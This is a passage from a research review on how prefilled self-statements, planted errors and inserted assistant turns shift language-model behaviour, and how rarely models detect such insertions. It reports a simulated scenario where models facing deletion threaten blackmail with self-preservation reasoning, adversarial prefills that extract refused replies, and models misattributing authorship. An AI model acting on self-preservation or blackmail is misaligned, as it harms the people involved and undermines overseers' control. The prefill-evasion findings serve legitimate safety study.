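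Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, makes a model less likely to continue a pattern in its context. They also note that the models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking non-thinking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns helped.

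The inserted text in this experiment consists of examples of the measured behaviour, so a model can continue a run of wrong sums without any view of its own ability. The same task could compare the effects of past errors and self-description. One group of runs would have a correct history plus the sentence "I often make slips in arithmetic", and another would have a history with 20% wrong answers and no such sentence. If only the errors lowered accuracy, that would suggest that a model's apparent past behaviour affects it more than its apparent statements about itself.

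*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether a model follows an instruction or a pattern of prefilled replies that contradicts it. The user told the model how to reply to every question, for example always with "I love being helpful". The researchers then inserted between one and 50 assistant replies that did something else, such as always answering "I hate being helpful", and recorded which the model's next reply followed. The inserted replies in this example are self-statements, but the experiment measured only whether the model repeated them, not whether they changed its other behavior.

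Across all lengths of history, 13 models followed instructions to give a fixed phrase in 27% of trials. After three inserted replies, only six still did so more than half the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. A prefill effect measured in one model may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect in another.

The content of the self-statement also mattered. When models were told to say "I love being helpful" and the inserted replies said "I hate being helpful", they followed the instruction in 32% of trials. With the two sentences swapped, they followed it in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, following 87% of instructions to say something true or in line with its training and 6% of instructions to say the opposite. An inserted sentence may have a much smaller effect when it conflicts with a model's training than when it agrees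 with it.

Models were less likely to continue the pattern when the replies were full answers, such as translations, code or answers that expressed a dislike of being helpful. They followed the instruction in 43% of these trials. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two further tasks. In the first, the replies labeled each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but takes only one word. Models copied this pattern about as readily as a fixed phrase. In the second, the replies gave varied facts on a set topic, whatever the question was. Models continued this pattern about as rarely as they continued the full answers, or more rarely. Repetition of the same words therefore seems to account for much of the effect. Three identical self-descriptions could have a large effect just because the words repeat, so three paraphrases would be a fairer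 test of whether a model's statements about itself change what it does.

Reasoning helped here too, but less completely than with the running totals. It raised the rate of following fixed-phrase instructions from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B, and the rate for full answers from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2. Hermes sometimes reasoned its way to the instructed reply and then gave the other one. The result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because a model can add a number correctly without considering its earlier answers, whereas here it has to decide whether to follow the instruction or the established pattern.

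### Predictions that models make about themselves

In another version of the fixed-phrase experiment, Camassa and Shiller asked the model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern, then asked the final question. The prediction stays in the conversation as a statement about the model, but the model, not the researcher, writes it.

On average, asking for a prediction lowered the rate of following the instruction by less than 3 percentage points, but the rate changed much more in some models, and in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted in only 5% of trials that it would follow the instruction, and its rate of following it fell by 27 points, moving towards its predictions. GPT-5.2 also usually predicted that it would follow the pattern, but its rate of following the instruction rose by 23 points, moving away from its usual prediction.

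Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example of a model whose statements about itself had little influence on what it did. It predicted in 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%. In about 79% of trials it predicted one reply and gave the other, even though the prediction appeared immediately above the reply. Without the request for a prediction, it had followed the instruction 99% of the time, so the request and the prediction together lowered the rate by about 6 points at most.

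We can't attribute these changes to the predictions alone, because the question that asks for a prediction also reminds the model of the instruction and the pattern. In GPT-5.2, the reminder might have helped more than the prediction hurt. Prefilling each possible prediction after the same question would separate the two effects, as in the sycophancy example.

### How long an effect lasts

The influence of an inserted sentence may fade as a conversation goes on. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, compared a single assertion with a stance built up over many turns. The assertion initially shifted the model by 0.71 on the study's measure of drift, but the shift shrank by about 80% per turn, to 0.056, even though the assertion stayed in the conversation.

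If a prefilled self-description faded at the same rate, its effect k turns later would be

Δ_k = Δ_0 × 0.2^k

where Δ_0 is the initial effect. The 16-point effect in the booking example would be about 3 points one turn later and less than 1 point after two. With 400 replies per cell, the researcher would probably find nothing after a single intervening turn. Detecting the 3-point effect would take about 3,700 replies per cell. The rate of decay for self-descriptions may be quite different, but a null result late in a conversation clearly doesn't rule out an effect at the start.

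The longer-lasting stance was how the model positioned itself towards a user, from encouraging them to rely on other people to presenting itself as their only support. Chen used system prompts to establish one stance or the other over a conversation, then switched to a generic system prompt and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two versions remained about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Shuffling the turns that had established the stance did not remove the difference, and the stance stopped strengthening after about six turns.

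Chen also introduced turns that pushed the model away from its established stance. The model hardly returned to its earlier position when those turns stayed in the conversation, but deleting them restored it, as one would expect if the stance depends on the accumulated text. The experiments used small open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and human raters agreed about the stance only in extreme cases, so Chen bases the claims on contrasts between the extremes. The accumulated text also included the user's messages and many examples of the model's conduct, so it is closer to Sinha and colleagues' planted errors than to a self-description. The result therefore doesn't show that repeating "I am careful" over six turns would make its effect last.

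In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared what models said with what they did. They asked a model for its view on a moral, safety or political question and gave it a task in which its choice of action or tool implied a view. For example, a model might oppose single-use plastics and then have to order utensils. They repeated both measurements after the model had debated another model for ten rounds or read at length about political subjects. The table shows how often the models' stated views and their behavior changed.

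| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

Actions changed less often than stated views in most of these comparisons, but after debate Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed much more often than its stated views. Changes in a model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes, since they can be more or less frequent than changes in its actions. Some answers would also change if the researchers asked the same question twice, so the smaller percentages are hard to interpret.

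The timing also differed. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the second model's stated views changed early and then levelled off, while its actions kept changing. A researcher who measured both after two rounds could conclude that the text affects only what the model says. Geng and colleagues measured both immediately after the exchange, so their results don't show whether either change would last through a different conversation.

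In one check relevant to traits, they masked the sentences in the reading material most closely related to the survey questions, and the shifts often remained. With conservative texts, for instance, Grok 4 changed 90% of its views after reading the originals and 83% to 90% with up to 200 sentences masked. This check used only ten survey topics, but it suggests that text can change a model's answers without discussing the subject of the question. A trait description would have to work this way to affect an unrelated task. However, the reading material was up to 80,000 words long, while a typical prefilled self-description has about five words.

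### The results side by side

The effects below are in different units and come from different designs, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babu and colleagues | Model's own description in the system prompt | Similarity to its usual choices on 110 questions | Fell from 0.979 to 0.918; with unrelated prose, to between 0.942 and 0.954 |
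| Hao and Ho | Training on definitions of "I" | Rejecting a proposal to end what "I" refers to | Rose by 8 to 52 points |
| *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* | Sampled choice placed in the conversation | Later stated preference | Matched the choice in about 99% of continuations |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Model's own questionnaire answers, kept or removed | Correlation with behaviour | Sycophancy: 0.47 kept, −0.07 removed; honesty: 0.67 kept, 0.53 removed |
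| Lehr and colleagues | Essay by the model, ordered or chosen | Ratings of the essay's subject | 0.81 to 0.95 standard deviations if ordered, 1.09 to 1.24 if chosen |
| Sinha and colleagues | Errors planted in the model's earlier answers | Accuracy at turn 100 | Fell as errors increased; stable in Qwen3 models with thinking |
| Camassa and Shiller | Inserted replies that contradict an instruction | Following the instruction in the next reply | 27% for fixed phrases, 43% for full answers |
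| Chen | One assertion, or a stance built over many turns | Change that remains later in the conversation | Assertion: shrank by about 80% per turn; stance: still about 60 points apart |
| Geng and colleagues | Ten rounds of debate | Changed views and changed actions | GPT-5: 54.7% of views, 40.6% of actions |

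## When the model notices or resists the inserted text

A prefilled self-description can substitute for a model's own statement only if the model treats it as its own. A model that notices that "I am a daring assistant" is out of character could ignore the sentence, tell the user it didn't write it, or become more cautious than usual. If the experiment then finds no effect, the model's reaction to the insertion may be the cause, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of sentences the model writes itself.

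Suppose a sentence changes behaviour by 16 percentage points when the model takes it as its own and by e points when the model notices it. If the model notices in a share d of the runs, the average effect is

(1 − d) × 16 + d × e

If the model notices the inserted sentence in 35% of runs and the sentence has no effect in those runs, the experiment finds an average effect of 10.4 points instead of 16. If the model notices in half of the runs and shifts 16 points in the opposite direction when it does, the average is zero, even though the sentence changed behaviour in both groups of runs.

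### How often models detect and resist a prefill

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects the inserted text if it can report, when asked, that someone inserted text in its turn. It resists if it returns to its usual behaviour despite the text, whether or not it detects the insertion.

Noticing and resisting are both hard to measure with harmful or controversial text, because a model that refuses to continue it may be objecting to its content rather than its origin. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that the tested model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for either the model's usual answer (same direction) or the other one (opposite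 direction) in a reasoning block, an unfinished reply or a completed earlier turn.

Detection was measured by asking the model afterwards whether any of the assistant's text had come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning. Resistance was measured by having another model judge whether the final answer departed from the inserted position. The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's results for opposite-direction text.

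| Placement | Detected | Detected, but followed the text | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Unfinished reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Completed earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never flagged a conversation that the researchers had not altered. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, the model resisted 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not detect the insertion. When the text was in an unfinished reply, the model usually went along with it, even when it could later say that the text wasn't its own. Across all eight models, placements and directions, detection accuracy and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

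A completed earlier turn is the most practical place to put a self-description, and it had the lowest detection rate. But in 28% of those runs, the model returned to its usual answer without detecting the inserted text, so an experimenter who checked only for detection would have missed these cases.

### Style and preference

Rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Resistance depended instead on the direction of the argument, and text that argued in the opposite direction multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32.4, depending on the model. In Gemini 3 Flash, however, rewording left the detection rate unchanged, while opposite-direction arguments raised it.

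The effect of direction suggests that a model often resists inserted text without recognizing it as inserted. A model that firmly prefers wildflower gardens may return to that preference after a paragraph praising lawns, whoever wrote the paragraph. Wang and colleagues also grouped questions by how consistently Claude Opus 4.5 had answered them. Resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed flat. A model should therefore resist text about traits it describes differently from one conversation to the next less than text about traits it always claims.

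When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, with five of its own ordinary answers as examples, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same, its detection rate in the reasoning placement fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less.

A model that seems unable to detect insertions may detect them when the difference in style is larger. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of passages rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect. DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% of the passages in that dialect.

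The test closest to self-descriptions used 331 higher-stakes questions. Some asked whether the model would say a given sentence about itself, such as "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me", and the rest asked for moral judgements. In the reasoning placement, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, but its detection fell nearly to chance, with a balanced accuracy of 52.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions the model flags and the share of its own text it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. When the model objected openly, it blamed the question or apologised for its own earlier answer, and almost never said that someone else had written the text.

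The model might likewise reject "I have no restrictions" as its own mistake and behave as usual. In that case, a detection question would not reveal a problem. The comparison is imperfect because the inserted text in these tests gave arguments for an answer to the question being asked, and the published rates combine self-statements with moral judgements.

### What a detection rate depends on

Detection rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. With the standard question, Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy for opposite-direction reasoning was 72% in one comparison. Accuracy rose to 96% when the model could reason first, and to 86% when the prompt described how prefills work and what to look for. Asking only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, without mentioning insertion, lowered accuracy in every placement. The published detection rates of 9% to 35% are therefore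 closer to a minimum than to a fixed property of the model.

Models almost never mention inserted text unless asked about it. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and gave the edited conversations to 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 did well when asked to rate how likely it was that the turn had been inserted, with an AUROC of 0.80. But every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies when it was only asked to continue the conversation.

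A warning at the start of the conversation changes the behaviour being measured. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 points. It also made the model depart more often from text that nobody had altered. In the completed-turn placement, these false alarms rose from 1% to 12%.

A model may correctly detect inserted text for a trivial reason. The researchers classified the reasons Claude Opus 4.5 gave in the 2,322 cases where it detected the text. When the text was in its reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, mainly the visible reasoning tags, which it rarely writes when answering casual questions. The 34% in the table is therefore partly a reaction to the experimenters' workaround. When the text was in an unfinished reply, it most often cited a voice unlike its own (77%), followed by claims to experiences it doesn't have, such as tasting sweets (57%). *Can Reasoning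 Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a test that altered the first half of a model's reasoning in half of the examples and had the model continue. Accuracy at detecting the changes was usually close to chance.

Two further cues appeared in longer transcripts. The first was a set of metadata tags that one software path had added to some assistant messages. The tags were invisible in the transcript viewer but were sent to the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing them shifted its answers about authorship by 24 points in chat transcripts. The second cue was whether the work had succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that passed its tests, it said it had written the fix and remembered "the whole thinking process".

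In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to get ten open-weight models to give replies they would normally refuse to give. They then asked the models whether they had meant the replies and, separately, whether someone had inserted text into them. The models said they had meant 25.3% of the replies. Three of the Qwen3 models denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill.

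Nguyen and colleagues also tried prefills of the same length that were harmless and unrelated to the request. Qwen models then disowned prefilled replies no more often than natural ones, which suggests that they had been reacting to harmful content. Gemma models still disowned prefilled replies more often. Disowning a reply can therefore reflect disapproval of its content in one model and something closer to recognition of inserted text in another.

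### Entropy and surprise

A model can also react to foreign text in ways that never reach its answers about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the model's output, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two.

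Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower when a chat model continues its own text than when it processes off-policy text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but these texts differ in format and kind of writing as well as in author. The gap was smaller when models were given each other's answers to the same questions in the assistant's turn. It was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially zero for models of about 2 billion. This smaller gap is more relevant to a prefill written in a plausible assistant style.

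Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. If the model samples its own tokens, their average surprise equals H. A token supplied by someone else can be much more surprising. Suppose H is 0.5 nats and the inserted word "daring" had a probability of 1%. Its surprise is 4.6 nats, about nine times what the model would expect. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended single tokens to fixed contexts and found that the next entropy, H′, roughly followed

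(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar for chat and web text. The constant β was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere, so in a chat, entropy falls even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the model's internal representation of surprise was changed directly, higher surprise produced higher entropy, so the link is causal.

The effect can last well beyond the inserted words. When the instruct model is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it tends to choose a food before it writes anything. If the experimenter then starts its answer with "Haggis is", entropy is higher over roughly the next 300 tokens than when the user asks about haggis directly. The prefill came from the model's own answer to the direct question, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the higher entropy.

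A self-statement can change a model's behavior simply because it is unexpected, regardless of the trait it describes. Suppose a model normally asks for missing details in 90% of runs, but in only 80% after "I am a daring assistant" is inserted. The statement could have made the model less careful, or an unexpected sentence could have made its choices more random. "I am a left-handed assistant" may be just as unexpected, but it has no bearing on care. If it lowers the rate by the same amount, surprise is the better explanation.

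Inserted text often disturbs a model without the model accurately reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was writing. Entropy rose afterwards in all 19 open-weight models, and surprise rose by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they did comment, they usually invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. The model with the largest rise remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while the model that remarked on it most often, in 46% of replies, had a much smaller rise. These substitutions were bizarre and repeated, and they derailed most answers, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to a single well-formed inserted sentence.

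### How a model decides whether it meant something

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model relies on something other than surprise to answer questions about authorship, so measuring entropy may not be a substitute for asking it. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers took a conversation in which the user had asked for any food and the prefill had supplied haggis, and replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from a request for haggis. The text stayed the same, but the prefill now matched what the model had apparently been asked for.

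Before the change, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects. Afterwards the probability was below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. The change worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed itself, so the model seems to compare its answer with an earlier intention only when asked. The part of the change along the representations of entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect, so low entropy and a verdict of "me" are separate kinds of evidence.

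Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had made a similar comparison in Claude models. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, and prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. The next user message asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. In other runs, Lindsey added an activity pattern representing bread while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

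Several controls support this reading. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the prefill, while the model read the follow-up question. The effect depended on whether the model had been internally prepared to say the word before it appeared. It was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, whereas two other introspective tasks depended on a layer about two-thirds of the way through, so a model that is good at one kind of self-report may not be good at another. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable, and each experiment used only one or a few prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, add that open models can often tell that something is anomalous but not identify it. An experimenter should therefore put more weight on whether a model flags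 an insertion than on its account of what was inserted.

If the same comparison applies to self-statements, a cautious model may treat "I am a careful assistant" as its own text and "I am a daring assistant" as inserted, even though the same researcher wrote both. The two statements in a matched pair would then differ in how likely the model is to treat them as inserted, as well as in content.

### Checks for an experiment on self-statements

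Asking the model whether text was inserted would act as a warning, so the experimenter can ask in a copy of the conversation instead of the one that supplies the main result. In each version below, the user has first asked the model to describe itself.

| Version | Assistant's answer | Next user message | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | "I am a daring assistant." | "Book us a table for Friday." | Behaviour |
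| Detection copy | "I am a daring assistant." | A question about who wrote the answer | Detection |
| Untouched copy | The model's own answer, freshly generated | The same question | False alarms |
| Pasted copy | That same answer, inserted by the experiment's software | Each of the two messages, in separate runs | Formatting artefacts |

The copy should branch off before the task, so that resisting the text doesn't raise the detection rate. Wang and colleagues asked their question after the model had responded, and in the completed-turn placement half of the detections cited a contradiction between the earlier answer and the later one. A model that resisted the text had created a clue that the text was foreign.

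Researchers need to measure false alarms for each model and task. Claude Opus 4.5 had none on the preference questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on a set of coding tasks. A high rate of "not me" answers on those tasks would be worthless as evidence of detection. Asking the question in at least two ways, one of which doesn't mention insertion, shows how much the rate depends on the prompt.

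The untouched and pasted copies contain the same words, so they should produce the same results apart from chance. If they don't, the software has probably altered the text, for example by dropping a reasoning block or adding a tag, and the raw text sent to the model will show what changed. The pasted answer can also serve as the sampled statement to compare with a hand-written one.

Resistance is harder to identify here than in the preference experiments, where the inserted text favoured one of two answers and a return to the other was visible. If a model books a table as usual after "I am a daring assistant", it may have resisted the sentence, or the sentence may have been irrelevant to the task. Signs of resistance include a correction ("Actually, I'm fairly cautious"), a refusal to endorse the description when the user asks about it, and a change in the opposite direction, such as asking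 for more details than the model does after a neutral sentence. These signs can still miss cases. In the completed-turn placement, 53% of Claude Opus 4.5's resisting replies gave the usual answer without acknowledging the earlier one.

Inserting a self-description that matches the model's existing tendency helps test whether resistance explains a lack of effect. A cautious model has little reason to resist "I am a careful assistant." If that sentence changes its behaviour relative to a neutral sentence but "I am a daring assistant" doesn't, resistance is a plausible reason that "daring" had no effect. If neither changes its behaviour, resistance is a less likely explanation, provided the task leaves room for the model to become more careful.

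### Why detected runs should stay in the analysis

Dropping every run in which the model detected the insertion can make an effect appear where none exists, because the content of the inserted sentence affects whether the model detects it.

In an invented experiment, a model receives 400 booking tasks, 200 worded formally and 200 casually. It asks for missing details in 80% of formal tasks and 20% of casual ones, and inserting the sentence "I am a daring assistant" changes neither rate. When the inserted sentence is neutral, the model never detects it and asks for details in 50% of all tasks. The daring sentence seems more out of place in formal conversations, so the model detects it in 60% of those and 10% of casual ones.

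| Tasks | Runs with "daring" | Left after dropping detected runs | Runs left in which the model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 200 | 80 | 64 |
| Casual | 200 | 180 | 36 |
| Total | 400 | 260 | 100 |

The remaining rate is 100/260, or 38%. This is 12 points below the 50% rate for the neutral sentence, so "daring" appears to lower the rate even though it had no effect.

Dropping the same tasks from the neutral runs would remove this error, but the result would then mostly describe casual requests. This fix would also fail if detection and behaviour vary together across repeated runs of one task. For example, the model might be more likely both to detect the inserted text and to ask about the booking in runs where it reasons more carefully.

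Nguyen and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they tested whether extra training improved recognition. Their main analysis covered only prompts on which the prefill had changed whether the model refused. The training could change which prompts those were, so they measured its effect on all held-out prompts instead.

The main estimate should likewise include every run, with the detection rate for each sentence beside it. To test whether detection affects the result, the experimenter can randomly assign each run either a sentence in the model's own style or a version reworded by another model, which should be easier to detect. Suppose the model detects the first version in 5% of runs and the second in 40%. If the effect of "careful" rather than "daring" is 15 points with both versions, detection probably isn't distorting the result much. If the effect is 15 points with the first version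 but 6 with the second, detection may be reducing it, although the rewording could also have weakened the claim. Showing another model both versions and asking how careful the speaker sounds would help to rule that out.

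## What a prefill effect implies about the model's ordinary self-descriptions

In the invented example, inserting "I am a careful assistant" raises the rate at which the model asks for missing details by 16 percentage points. This would show that the sentence can change behaviour, but not how much such sentences contribute to the model's ordinary behaviour. That also depends on how often the model writes them unprompted, and on whether they then have the same effect as the inserted one.

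### The share of a difference that runs through the text

Suppose model A asks for missing details in 60% of tasks and model B in 40%, and that A also calls itself careful more often. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of conversations in which each model makes the statement before doing the task, and let e be the statement's effect. The part of the 20-point gap that runs through the text is

(q_A − q_B) × e

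If A makes the statement in 30% of conversations and B in 10%, this is (0.30 − 0.10) × 16 = 3.2 points, or about a sixth of the gap.

The formula comes from writing each model's rate of asking as r + q × e, where r is the rate if it never called itself careful, q is how often it does, and e is how many percentage points doing so adds. For A, r is 60 − 0.30 × 16 = 55.2%, and for B it is 40 − 0.10 × 16 = 38.4%, so the models would still differ by 16.8 points if neither ever called itself careful.

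Since q_A − q_B can't exceed 1, the statement can't account for more than e. Even if A always made it and B never did, it would explain 16 of the 20 points. The statement can have a large influence on both models and still explain little of the gap. If both made it in 90% of conversations, it would raise each model's rate by 14.4 points and contribute nothing to the gap.

### What can make the calculation wrong

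The formula assumes that the statement has the same effect in both models. This will often be wrong, because models differ widely in how strongly inserted text affects them. Suppose the effect is 16 points in A but 4 in B. The statement then raises A's rate by 4.8 points and B's by 0.4. No single number describes the statement's share of the gap, because the share depends on which change the researcher has in mind.

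| Change | Points of the gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Neither model makes the statement | 4.4 |
| A makes it as rarely as B | 3.2 |
| B makes it as often as A | 0.8 |

It helps to measure e separately in each model and report all three figures.

The effect may also vary between conversations. Perhaps A mostly calls itself careful when a user mentions money, and in those conversations it would nearly always ask for details anyway. Inserting the sentence into ordinary restaurant bookings would then overestimate the effect of A's spontaneous statements. An experiment can avoid this by inserting the sentence into a sample of the conversations in which A tends to write it.

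The 16-point difference is relative to the comparison sentence "I am a text-based assistant", but a model that doesn't call itself careful will usually say nothing about itself. The researcher therefore needs to compare against whatever the model would otherwise have written.

If the models make several kinds of statement, the researcher can add up their contributions:

Σ_k (q_A,k − q_B,k) × e_k

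This works only if the effects add. Two sentences that both call the model careful may together have little more effect than one.

### Counting statements and testing whether they act like insertions

The frequencies of self-descriptions have to be measured in the setting of interest, because the format and the question strongly affect how models describe themselves. When Šekrst asked a small instruction-tuned model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, the same model wrote as an AI in 12 of 25 entries. Removing the chat template changed the tuned models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question did. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the counts don't carry over to current assistants, but current assistants' self-descriptions probably also need to be counted in the right format.

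Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, made a similar calculation for Qwen3-8B. They asked the model whether to interview a job candidate and changed only the name on the application, to suggest either a Black woman or a White man. They grouped similar sentences from the model's reasoning, counted how often each group appeared for each candidate, and estimated each group's effect by having the model continue from before and after a sentence in that group. The differences in frequency had a correlation of 0.25 with the estimated effects. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between the candidates.

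The 77.5% figure is not an estimate for self-descriptions, because the sentences were about the candidate and so bore directly on the decision. The regression also didn't use the measured effects, and it can attribute influence to a sentence that only states a decision. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning has already determined it.

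Identical words at the same point in a conversation have the same effect whether the model wrote them or a researcher inserted them, but researchers usually insert sentences where the model would not have written them. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated company, where an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. The researchers added sentences to the models' reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

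Hand-written sentences, sentences from other models, and even sentences the same model had written in a different run had effects close to zero on average. The researchers then had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail. So a sentence in the model's own style has little effect on average if it doesn't fit the reasoning before it.

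A test that prefills a hand-written "I am a careful assistant" may underestimate the effect of the model's own statements. But a sentence generated for that exact moment may contain more information than the researcher intended. For example, an expression of doubt might also name a specific flaw in the plan, which could explain part of its larger effect.

One result from the same scenario suggests the opposite. Without prefilling, the models sometimes wrote sentences about their own survival that are close to self-statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing the content of these sentences from the reasoning changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger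 effect. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had little effect, whether or not the model had generated them for that point. In this one scenario, a model's statement of its priorities seems to have had little effect on its choice.

The same method would work for carefulness. The researcher would sample a thousand answers to "How would you describe yourself?", separate those that mention being careful from those that don't, and let the model continue from each to the booking task. This estimates e for statements the model makes without a prefill. As with any spontaneous statements, the answers that mention being careful may differ from the rest in other ways too.

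### How much self-descriptions differ between models

The text of a self-description can explain a difference in how two models behave only if the models describe themselves differently, and *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that they mostly don't. The study covered nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations from six companies. Each evaluation measured the rate of a behaviour in many situations. The one for sycophancy, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and treated each exam subject as a separate situation. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then compared these predictions with its behaviour and with predictions from other sources.

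| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
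| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched that model's own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

If self-descriptions are this generic, q_A − q_B will often be small. Suppose one model calls itself careful in 93% of conversations and another does so in 90%. If saying so has a 16-point effect, it would make their behaviour differ by only about 0.5 points, though their behaviour may differ much more overall. In evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. A description that all the models share can't explain much of that variation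 unless it affects them differently.

However, the study doesn't measure q, because it collected predictions and the formula needs the frequency of unprompted statements. A model that often introduces itself as careful and one that never does might give the same answer when asked. Correlation also ignores the average level. If one model predicts a rate 30 points higher than another for every exam subject, their predictions are perfectly correlated even though they describe themselves quite differently.

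Even when self-descriptions are generic, their text could also explain why one model behaves differently from conversation to conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found a sycophancy correlation only within a single conversation, which may be an example, although the questionnaire's questions could have caused it.

### Statements in the prompt and statements in training

Developers can also train a self-description into a model, which often has large effects. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, compared training with prompting in ten open-weight models. They used six beliefs from cognitive therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained a copy of the model on about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The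 reactions expressed the belief but almost never named it.

The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which each item has six possible replies, one for each belief. On the kinds of items the training had not covered, such as how a person copes or explains an event, training made the models choose the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points. Describing the belief in the prompt raised the rate by 7 to 21 points, using whichever of five prompts worked best for each model. These prompts ranged from a single sentence to a character description with 32 example reactions.

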